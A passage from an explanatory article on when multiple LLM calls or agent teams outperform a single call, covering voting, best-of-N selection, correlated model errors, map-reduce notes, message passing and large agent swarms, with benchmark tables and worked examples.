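which is positive only if *p* is below *f* ÷ (*f* + *s*). As the single agent improves, the team has fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. In Tran and Kiela's test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team fixed 9% of the single agent's failures and spoiled 32% of its successes. If those rates held for easier and harder questions too, the team would help only when the single agent got less than about 22% right. It got 33% right. A better team, or a task with fewer hand-offs, would have a higher turning point, so 45% is unlikely to apply everywhere.

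Kim and colleagues express a similar reservation in the journal version, where they call their threshold a practical rule for choosing a design and not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of configurations on two further benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on programming and command-line work. But if nearly all of these configurations were above the threshold, always predicting "no benefit" would have been about as accurate.

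The full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it, yet it identifies the best design in 87% of cases. Both can be true because choosing a design requires ranking the options correctly, not predicting their exact scores.

The analysis also found that teams amplify errors, by an amount that depends on the single agent's success rate. The statistical support is fairly modest (*p* = 0.03), but a simple example shows how a team's structure could matter. Suppose five workers each have a 10% chance of making a mistake that spoils the result. If nobody checks their work, the result is wrong 41% of the time. A lead that catches 70% of the mistakes reduces this to 14%, though a mistake in the lead's own instructions can affect all five workers. Peers may correct each other's mistakes or copy them.

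### What a few more points cost

Leins and colleagues let each method run normally and measured the resources it used. They gave five open models 200 problems each from programming contests, chess puzzles and school maths competitions, and tested three methods that use several calls but don't divide the problem into parts. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and revises it up to twice. In best-of-N, it answers three times and picks one. In debate, two copies of the model answer, revise after reading each other's answers, and pass the results to a judge.

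Researchers who propose a complicated system may spend more time tuning its prompts than those of the simple system they compare it with. To avoid this, Leins and colleagues used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best, and set the same limit on tuning effort for every method. The exception was maths, where GEPA found no improvement and the team used a hand-written prompt.

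The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the five models. The token counts weight each output token as four input tokens.

| Method | Calls | Programming | Chess | Maths | Tokens relative to one tuned call |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Plain single call | 1 | 61.6 | 29.5 | 89.3 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Tuned single call | 1 | 61.5 | 31.0 | 87.9 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | up to 5 | 66.1 | 30.7 | 89.8 | 1.8–2.1 |
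| Best of three | 4 | 65.7 | 33.0 | 90.5 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Debate | 5 | 63.7 | 31.9 | 89.1 | 3.0–3.4 |

Self-Refine had the largest gain over a tuned single call, 4.6 points in programming, and used about twice the tokens. Debate used at least three times the tokens and wasn't significantly better than a tuned single call in any of the three domains.

Averages like these can hide how many tokens the additional right answers take. With GPT-OSS, one of the five models, debate raised the share of programming problems solved from 58% with a plain call to 70%, one of the larger gains in the study. The added tokens come to about 585,000 weighted tokens per extra problem solved, 16 times what the plain call used per solved problem. That may be worthwhile if a failure wastes a programmer's afternoon, but not if someone can easily spot the failure and run the problem again.

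There was no sign that making several calls helps most on hard problems. In programming, Self-Refine gained 10.4 points on the second-hardest quarter of the problems and 2.0 on the hardest. Leins and colleagues suggest that extra calls are of little use when the model can't produce a workable solution. They tested for a benefit that steadily rises or falls with difficulty, so they could easily have missed one that peaks on moderately hard problems.

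The results also varied a lot between models. In programming, best-of-three beat the tuned single call by 18 points with GLM 4.7 Flash and lost to it by 4 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. But GEPA had tuned all the prompts on DeepSeek. The tuned single-call prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 10 points over a plain call and lowered GLM's by 10.5. Compared with the plain call, best-of-three gained 7.5 points with GLM and 6 with DeepSeek. So most of the difference in results between the two models comes from how well the tuned single-call prompt suited each one.

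Several attempts can also help because there is a better chance that at least one finishes. In chess, Gemma 4 reached its limit of 120,000 output tokens without giving an answer on 49 of 200 plain calls and 97 of 200 tuned ones. Having more chances to finish may explain much of Gemma's 12-point gain from best-of-three over the tuned call.

### One long plan or many short steps

In these tests of debate, revision and repeated answers, the extra calls brought in no outside information, but in office automation each step can return something the model didn't know. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared one long call with many short ones on this kind of work. The team is from the University of North Carolina and Workato, an automation software company.

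The model has to carry out a company's written procedure, such as checking for a duplicate record before creating a new one. In the planned version, the model writes the whole workflow in one call, including branches, loops and what to do if a step fails. Ordinary software then runs it without calling the model again. In the step-by-step version, the model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next. These short calls run one after another, so they lack the speed of a parallel map step.

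The benchmark has 650 procedures and 3,220 cases, about five per procedure. It simulates tools such as Slack and Salesforce. The main score is the average of how closely a run followed the procedure and whether it made the right changes. The last two columns show the step-by-step version's calls and output tokens as multiples of the other version's.

| Model | Score, planned | Score, step by step | Calls | Output tokens |
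| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 | 19.6× | 4.3× |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 | 15.4× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.4 | 47.8 | 35.4× | 3.3× |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.6 | 53.3 | 27.0× | 5.3× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 51.8 | 66.9 | 17.5× | 2.4× |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9 | 68.4 | 18.4× | 1.4× |

Every model scored higher working step by step than with a plan, but the gap fell from 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Opus 5. On a stricter score, which counts a case only if both the changes and the final output are right, Opus 5 still did much better step by step (55.3%) than with a plan (32.3%).

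The call ratios of 15 to 35 depend heavily on reuse, because the planned version wrote one workflow and used it for about five cases. Opus 5 made an average of 3.7 calls per case when working step by step, so the ratio would be 3.7 to 1 for a procedure that runs only once. By the team's estimate, it used about 1,400 output tokens to write a plan and about 400 for a step-by-step run, so a plan saves output tokens only from the fourth run on. Over thousands of runs, writing the plan adds almost no output tokens per run. The ratios also leave out the input that step-by-step calls resend.

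Much of the accuracy gap comes from plans that failed to produce a run the benchmark could score. Plans failed this way in 75% of cases with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% with Opus 5, while step-by-step runs almost never did. Without the failed cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's plans scored about 41, ten points below its step-by-step score, and Opus 5's scored about 64, less than five points below. The plans that worked may have been for easier procedures, so these smaller gaps probably understate planning's disadvantage somewhat. Still, much of the progress since GPT-3.5 seems to be in writing plans that run at all.

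Many of these failures can be avoided without calling a model at every step. Most of the faulty plans that the models later repaired had wrong tool arguments or wrong references between steps, which software can detect before anything runs. In tests on three models, letting the model rewrite its plan after seeing only the error messages from these checks produced about three quarters of the improvement it achieved when it also saw how the plan ran. This adds a few calls when writing the plan but none when running it.

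Long procedures are harder to plan. Averaged over 31 models, the gap between step-by-step and planning scores was 26 points for procedures with one or two tool calls and 38 for those with six or more. Almost all of the increase came from worse plans, since step-by-step scores barely changed. Giving the models the actual input before they planned didn't help on average.

### Predicting which design will win

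The structure of a task is the best guide to whether extra calls can help. When a model has to recall a chain of facts, dividing the work adds hand-offs but no new information. The *AgentOrch* procedures are also sequential, but each short call can use the result of the last action to correct course. Neither experiment includes a job like the thousand inspection reports, so Tran and Kiela's results are weak evidence against using a map step there.

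A single agent's success rate is a useful but insufficient guide to whether a team will help. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token cap, the DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well alone, at 41.7% and 42.8%, but debate lowered DeepSeek's score to 36.0% and raised Gemini's to 45.8%. Builders would do better to test both a single agent and a team on a few hundred of their own tasks, with the model they intend to use.

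Choosing a stronger model can matter far more than choosing a design. On FRAMES, Qwen3-30B never got more than 27.1% right with any design or token cap. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro, capped at 500 tokens, got 60%.

One call works better on a tight token budget, because splitting the budget can leave each worker with too few tokens to finish its reasoning. In Tran and Kiela's test, raising the cap from 500 to 10,000 tokens improved the ensemble's score from 31% to 42%, while the single agent improved by less than four points. Once the single agent stops improving, a builder with money left over can try more calls, but the results of Leins and colleagues suggest that using two to four times the tokens adds a few points at best.

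These experiments mostly compare designs that use the same model, so they don't show what a cheap model could do with a strong model's budget. Extra calls to a cheap model helped on the Towers of Hanoi because the model already got nearly every move right. Qwen's scores on FRAMES hardly improved after the first thousand or so tokens, probably because the model had never learned many of the facts, and asking it more often doesn't supply them.

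## Whether the combining step can recover the right answer

If a model never produces the right answer, no way of combining its calls can help. But often one of the calls gets it right and the system still returns a different answer.

A best-of-N system needs both coverage and selection, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured separately in *Large Language Monkeys*. Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Selection, which they call precision, is how well the system picks out a correct attempt when it has one.

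### The gap between finding and picking

The team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, attempt 128 maths problems 10,000 times each. At least one attempt was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. To pick an answer without knowing the solutions, the team tried a majority vote, choosing the attempt that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement among these methods between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

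Voting does badly when the right answer is rare, because it picks the most common answer. If the right answer turns up in 2% of attempts and some wrong answer in 20%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. A better verifier might find the rare correct attempts, because their reasoning tends to be sound. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to right answers on school maths problems, and over 90% were valid. For problems the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 12 chains were valid, excluding one problem with a wrong answer key.

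Correct answers are easier to select for proofs and programs, because a proof checker or a set of tests can do it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts by this cheap model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o (29.6% against 24.0%), for $10.80 instead of $39.

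But the same tests picked the winning attempts and graded them. A programmer fixing a bug rarely has tests for the finished fix, so 56% is what a system with near-perfect selection would get. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests could also give different results on the same code. Of 122 programming contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

Extra attempts make a flawed test more likely to pass a bad program. If a test wrongly passes 1% of bad programs, there is a 92% chance that it will pass at least one of 250 bad programs.

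### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that voting can become less accurate as the number of calls grows. When they had GPT-3.5 check 500 claims, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the calls per claim from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so a large enough vote was almost certain to be right. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always be wrong, making it less accurate than a single call.

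Suppose that every question has two possible answers. A model gets 70% of the questions right 85% of the time, and the other 30% right only 40% of the time. Three calls produce a right majority if all three are right or exactly two are. For a question that the model gets right with probability *p*, the chance of this is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is 93.9% for the easier questions and 35.2% for the harder ones. The same calculation for larger votes gives:

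| Calls per question | Easier questions right | Harder questions right | All questions right |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 76.3% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 77.8% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 77.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 70.6% |

With seven calls, accuracy on the easier questions is already close to its maximum, but adding more calls would still lower accuracy on the harder ones considerably. With unlimited calls, overall accuracy settles at 70%, slightly below that of a single call.

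The turning point follows from a simple fact about votes. Two more calls change the result only if the first *K* were split by a single vote and both new ones go the other way. In this example, two more calls therefore raise accuracy only as long as

0.7 × 0.70 × (0.85 × 0.15)^*m* > 0.3 × 0.20 × (0.40 × 0.60)^*m*, where *m* = (*K* + 1) ÷ 2

The left side is the gain on the easier questions and the right side is the loss on the harder ones, up to a common factor. The factors 0.70 and 0.20 are the differences between the chances of a right and a wrong answer in each group. The gain is larger than the loss when going from one call to three, three to five, and five to seven. After that the loss is larger, because close votes remain common on the harder questions.

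Chen, Davis and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate the best number of calls from a small sample of questions with known answers. Their method found the best number in every simulation, though the simulated questions had exactly two levels of difficulty, as the method assumes. A builder could also send questions with close votes to a stronger model or a person. With 101 calls, votes on the easier questions in the example would split about 85 to 15, and votes on the harder ones about 60 to 40.

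Taking a majority vote across repeated runs doesn't work if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, a 2026 paper in which models vote on behalf of individual people, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters. Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs did no better than one for the group that the models represented worst. Majority voting worked for MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi because its model was right most of the time on practically every step.

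### Whether different models make different mistakes

A builder can ask several models from different companies instead of asking one model many times, in the hope that their mistakes differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

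Pairs of models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the benchmark will count their agreement as a shared mistake. Brown and colleagues found that the only school maths problem a larger Llama model never "solved" in 10,000 attempts had a wrong key. But faulty keys would have to be very common to explain agreement rates two or three times what chance would produce.

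Statisticians express the effect of shared mistakes as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items out of 1,000, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges of this kind would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, here about 2.6. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

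*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. This estimate seems to be based on how much the models' answers agreed, but models can also agree because they are right. The nine-judge figure is more informative because it is based only on errors.

Effective votes measure how much the share of right votes varies, not how accurate the result is. *Odds Law* also proves that as a vote between two answers grows very large, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. In the earlier example, that share is the 30% of questions that are harder. If shared influences never push the voters below even odds of being right, a large enough vote still finds the right answer, but it takes more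 votes.

So voting can reduce error substantially even when the models' errors are correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. If each model is 80% accurate and their tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.4, a vote among an unlimited number of them is wrong about 9% of the time. That is less than half the error of a single model, though with independent models the error would fall to zero.

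### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Tests of newer models show the same gap between coverage and selection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without internet access. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

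The 98.4% is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole "knows" the answers, because fifteen people guessing at random would be expected to cover 98.7% of four-option questions. Coverage is much stronger evidence when a lucky guess is unlikely, as with a working program or a proof.

Their conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is also too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the average, even though it gave Command R, at 57.7%, the same weight as Gemini. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared mistakes eliminated more than half of the possible gain. Voting is therefore reasonable for a builder who can't tell which model is best, but one who could test the models on a few hundred questions with known answers would have done better here by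 using only the top scorer.

### Judging the attempts instead of counting them

Because counting answers has these limits, some newer systems try to judge each attempt. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that the combining step should check whether the reasoning is valid. This is promising for problems like the school maths ones, where the rare right answers were mostly supported by sound reasoning.

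A model that checks other models' answers may make the same mistakes they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others against its own answers. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down stronger models on questions that only they got right. In a best-of-N system, such a judge would reject the rare correct answers that the repeated attempts are meant to produce.

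Another approach is to predict success from the model's internal state. Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Request Branch Orchestration for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, trained a small predictor on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. After every 16 tokens, the predictor estimates whether an attempt could already give the right answer. The system stops attempts that look finished, copies promising ones, and ends the job once enough answers agree.

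On three sets of maths and general knowledge questions, the method matched the accuracy of plain voting with 42% to 63% fewer tokens. But it still ends with a vote, so it doesn't fix mistakes that most attempts share. The predictor also needs training on questions with known answers, and it relies on the model's activations, which customers who use a closed model through its provider usually can't see.

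### What notes leave out

When calls process different parts of a text, the reduce step often has to put the right answer together from their notes, because no single call outputs it. Splitting the text can lose at least three kinds of information.

The most obvious obstacle to combining answers is that pieces can depend on each other. Page 3 of a contract may define "Service Failure" as an outage of more than four hours, while page 90 sets the penalty for a Service Failure. Finding out whether a three-hour outage costs anything requires both pages, but a call given only one of them may not recognise it as relevant. Even if every call is told what to look for, occasional misses add up. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a system in which several calls extract the relevant sentences and a final call reasons from them. If the answer needs four sentences from four pieces, and each call independently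 finds its sentence 95% of the time, the final call receives all four only 81% of the time.

Contradictions can disappear in the same way. Suppose an inspection report from March says that a valve is new, and one from August says that the original valve is still in place. Neither statement describes a fault by itself, so if the calls were told to list faults, neither set of notes will mention the valve. The combining step then can't find the contradiction, however strong its model is.

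When the same item appears in several parts of an archive, the combined count can be wrong even if every call is right. If ten calls each find eight different suppliers in their part, the whole archive may have anywhere from 8 to 80, and the ten counts aren't enough to determine the total. The calls have to return the suppliers' names so that the reduce step can remove duplicates. That step then has to match different versions of the same name, such as "Officer Smith" and "J. Smith", which is the problem DocETL's resolve operation deals with.

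The remedy in all three cases is to have the map step return more than its conclusion. In LLM×MapReduce, a system for long texts that a Chinese research team published in 2024, each call uses a fixed format to return the information it extracted, its reasoning, its answer and a confidence score. If these notes are too long for one context window, the system first merges them in groups, keeping the same format. When two answers conflict, the final call can go back to the extracted information or give more weight to the more confident answer. To keep scores from separate calls comparable, the prompt includes examples of what deserves high or low confidence. The team reported that the system outperformed several open and commercial long-context models.

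The extracted facts probably help more reliably than the scores do. A call that lacks relevant context can give a wrong answer a high score. The call that misread a dance as a marriage proposal had nothing in its input to cast doubt on that reading, and a high score would have helped the mistake survive. If the notes include the original sentence, a later call with the ball in its context can correct the mistake.

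### When one call has to read everything

More detailed notes also lengthen the input to the reduce step. A 1-million-token window would hold notes on 5,000 inspection reports at 200 tokens per report, but only 1,000 reports at 1,000 tokens each. A builder can merge the notes in layers, but each layer could lose more information.

Direct messages between workers avoid part of this overhead, because each worker reads only what is relevant to it. In the message-passing system of Liu, Arora and colleagues, a thread can write commands to start new threads, send a message to named threads, wait for messages, or stop. Ordinary software delivers the messages and keeps each thread's context until it stops.

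On a 25 × 25 Sudoku grid, each cell shares a row, column or box with 64 of the other 624 cells, so its thread has to follow about a tenth of the grid. The team compared threads that message each other directly with a version in which a central thread collected the results after each round and started new workers. On 9 × 9 puzzles, the threads using direct messages solved every puzzle in 15 seconds on average, while the central version solved 93% in 60 seconds. Doubling the number of cells made the longest context about 3.5 times as long in the central version and about 2.1 times as long with direct messages.

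Direct messages can also reduce waiting. In a second test, threads searched for a set of true-or-false values that satisfied a list of logical conditions. With a central combiner that waits for every thread, the search takes as long as its slowest branch. With direct messages, the first thread to find a solution reports it, and the software stops the others. This was faster at every size tested, especially when some branches were much longer than others.

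These puzzles suit the method, and the team had trained a small model for each. A harder test used LongBench-v2, 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 2 million words. Here the models got only a prompt. A lead gave each worker one part of the text, read their summaries, and could then ask individual workers for details. The team compared this with the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, whose workers lose their context once they have answered. With the stronger of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B, the results were:

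| Type of question | Message passing | Recursive model |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| One document | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Several documents | 47.2% | 40.0% |
| Learning from long examples | 49.4% | 38.3% |
| Long dialogues | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Code repositories | 28.0% | 52.0% |
| Structured data | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| **All questions** | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| **Average time** | 102 s | 224 s |

Message passing was as accurate overall as the recursive model and took less than half the time, but it did far worse on code and structured data. Much of that difference is probably because the recursive model can write programs to search its input, and a program can count the rows of a table exactly, which a chain of summaries can't do. With the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, message passing was faster and more accurate, at 37.8% compared with 29.7%.

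This test mainly supports keeping workers available for follow-up questions. The workers reported to the lead and didn't need to write to each other, so the lead still had to read a summary from each one. Follow-up questions address the weakness of one-way notes because, when something seems to be missing, the lead can query the worker that still has the original text.

Liu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that workers need to know whom to message and when, and that in open-ended tasks this may take careful prompting or more training. In Sudoku, the rules determine this in advance. The worker that reads about the new valve in March doesn't know that another worker has a report that contradicts it. It could message every other worker about every valve, but then each worker would again have to read messages from all the others. Otherwise, a central reader has to see both notes to notice the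 contradiction.

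## Whether more agents add ability or only speed

A thousand calls that each read one inspection report will finish sooner than one agent that reads the reports in turn, but they won't find anything that the one agent couldn't. When many agents work on the same hard problem, it is less clear whether they only get the same results sooner or get results that a single agent couldn't reach however long it worked.

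A test with a deadline can't show whether more agents add ability or only speed. If 100 agents solve a problem in two hours and 10 agents don't, the 10 may have needed only another hour. A test shows added ability only if the smaller group still fails when given more time, or more of whatever else limits it.

By that standard, the multi-agent tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 mostly show a gain in speed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and that further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. The step from one agent to ten could still include a gain in ability.

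### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. The run used about 10,000 agents at once and took 88 hours, according to the futurist Ramez Naam. Many people took the result as a demonstration of what a swarm of agents can do.

Noam Brown, who has researched multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the unreleased model that the agents ran on. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on a podcast quoted by Understanding AI. He said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because runs of that size are expensive.

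Brown has been the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work, so he has little reason to play it down. But his 10% figure is a judgement that isn't based on a comparison. Even if the proof is correct, as OpenAI claims, it is one success with one group size, so it can't show what a smaller group would have done.

### How much speed a larger group buys

The Navier–Stokes run totaled 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. A single agent might need far less time, since agents in a large group duplicate some work and spend time messaging each other.

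Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes this loss with a parameter that economists use for human teams. If *n* agents work on a task together, then

speed-up = *n*^λ

A hundred agents are a hundred times as fast as one if λ = 1, and no faster if λ = 0. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Because *n* agents finish in 1 ÷ *n*^λ of the time one agent would need, their combined running time is *n*^(1 − λ) times that of one agent.

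Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as economists' estimates for people. That gives:

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Total cost | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total cost |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5.0× | 2.0× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4.0× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 32× | 126× | 7.9× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 631× | 15.8× |

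If the same range held for the Navier–Stokes run, one agent would have needed one to six years, and a thousand agents 12 to 18 days. OpenAI used a different model, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a company might pay for 10,000 agents even if the agents add only speed.

The formula can hold only over a limited range, because it sets no upper limit on speed-up, while a job's critical path limits how fast any number of agents can finish it. The formula also assumes that one agent would eventually finish. If a lone agent gets permanently stuck, there is no finite speed-up to measure, so an estimate of λ can't settle whether groups add ability.

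λ may not be constant either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of technological progress need to consider how quickly people get better at using large amounts of research effort at once. Training may help AI agents get better at this. Brown says OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Its earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents distracted them.

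### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

Naam thinks more agents help a lot with speed and much less with what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. He compares several rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the input to the power of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points. If they are weaker than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last.

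Naam argues that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. Forecasts that AI systems will soon improve themselves at an accelerating rate assume much higher returns. In one model he cites, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's range for λ, doubling the number of agents would make work go only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

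He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. The gap is suggestive, but many of those tokens may have gone to work other than starting experiments, and experiments also need computing power, which more agents don't supply.

One weakness of the argument is that test scores have a maximum. If a curve rises from 50% to 90% and then flattens, that may be partly because the last few problems are far harder than the rest, and not only because adding agents brings sharply diminishing returns. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his conclusions.

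### A game that only teams finished

The best evidence for added ability comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), by Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. The researchers gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory, with no lead agent or assigned roles. Each agent first claimed an approach that differed from those already taken, then posted its results and failures to a common log. The researchers told agents to adopt a peer's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of their own.

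One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a limited number of moves per level. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level. The table shows the share of games solved, averaged over 25 games, with 64 solo trials per game and 20 trials for each team size.

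| Group size | Independent agents | Communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But a team of five matches 33 independent agents, which would use 4.9 times as many tokens. The teams' advantage appeared only once each agent had used more than about 400,000 output tokens. Below that, the overhead of coordination outweighed its benefits.

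These averages depend on very few games. The teams of five solved only four of the 25, and two of those account for 87% of their gain over independent agents. Teams of five solved one of these two, a game called LP85, in 65% of their trials, while solo agents never solved it in 64 trials.

Sixty-four failures don't prove that a lone agent can't solve the game. An agent that succeeds 4.6% of the time would still fail 64 times in a row about once in 20. But five independent agents with that success rate would solve the game in only 21% of trials, so luck probably doesn't explain the team's 65%.

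Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as a team of five. On LP85 its success rate peaked at 10%. On another game, SB26, it never finished the last level, which the team finished in 15% of trials and five independent agents in about 8%. So on these two games, giving one agent more moves didn't make up for the lack of teammates. Part of the reason may be that the lone agent's context was crowded with a much longer history.

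In the reverse experiment, teams of five agents shared one agent's allowance of moves. They did worse than a single agent, and on LP85 they never got past the first level. Each agent seems to need enough moves to find something worth sharing.

A better model can eliminate the benefit of using a team. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it fails at most of these games, and they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. The ability a team adds is relative to one agent running the same model.

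### Building on another agent's failure

Park and colleagues also tested longer tasks. In one, agents write a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents each had three hours, so both groups used the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894.

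In the winning run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches as many filled squares as possible. Its program was slow and barely raised the score for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the idea using only the first agent's message, not its code, and made it fast enough to compare every orientation of every piece, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The strongest single agent had also tried maximising contact, but didn't get as far with it in three hours.

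In the other long task, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together for 96 hours got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. Near the end, one agent on the team had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970. It combined its version with part of a teammate's design and reached 1,959 bytes. If the agents had worked separately, best-of-N would have discarded the 1,993-byte version.

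These are the best runs, so they are weak evidence of how a typical team performs. But they show that a group can do more than its members could alone by combining two half-finished ideas, which independent attempts can't do however many a builder runs.

The benefit of communication between agents depends on whether they can tell which ideas are better. Without a reliable score, they can abandon a good solution for a worse one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the available feedback may not rank partial solutions reliably, two communicating agents did better than one attempt but no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues think the lack of a reliable score also explains why earlier studies found little benefit from debate.

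The researchers also ran the packing task with the same model for up to 72 hours. The better of two teams of four scored only 0.910, less than the best of the twenty teams that had three hours. Park and colleagues attributed this to the small number of long runs, which means the record came partly from teamwork and partly from picking the best of twenty teams.

### Best-of-N with teams

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this combination into a method they call parallel agent teams. A builder runs several small teams that can't see each other's work and keeps the best result. The method lies between running every agent separately and putting them all in one big team.

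The test covered 12 tasks and used the small open model Qwen3.8-27B. About 100 single agents and ten teams of ten attempted each task, and each agent usually had 12 hours. Team members worked in separate environments and could read and write posts in a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work. Scoring scales differ between tasks, but a higher score is always better.

| Task | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams of ten | Difference |
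| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Mapping underground structure from gravity data | 33.1 | 34.6 | +4.6% |
| Finding the source of polluted groundwater | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22.1% |
| Classifying the points of a network | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17.0% |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.7% |
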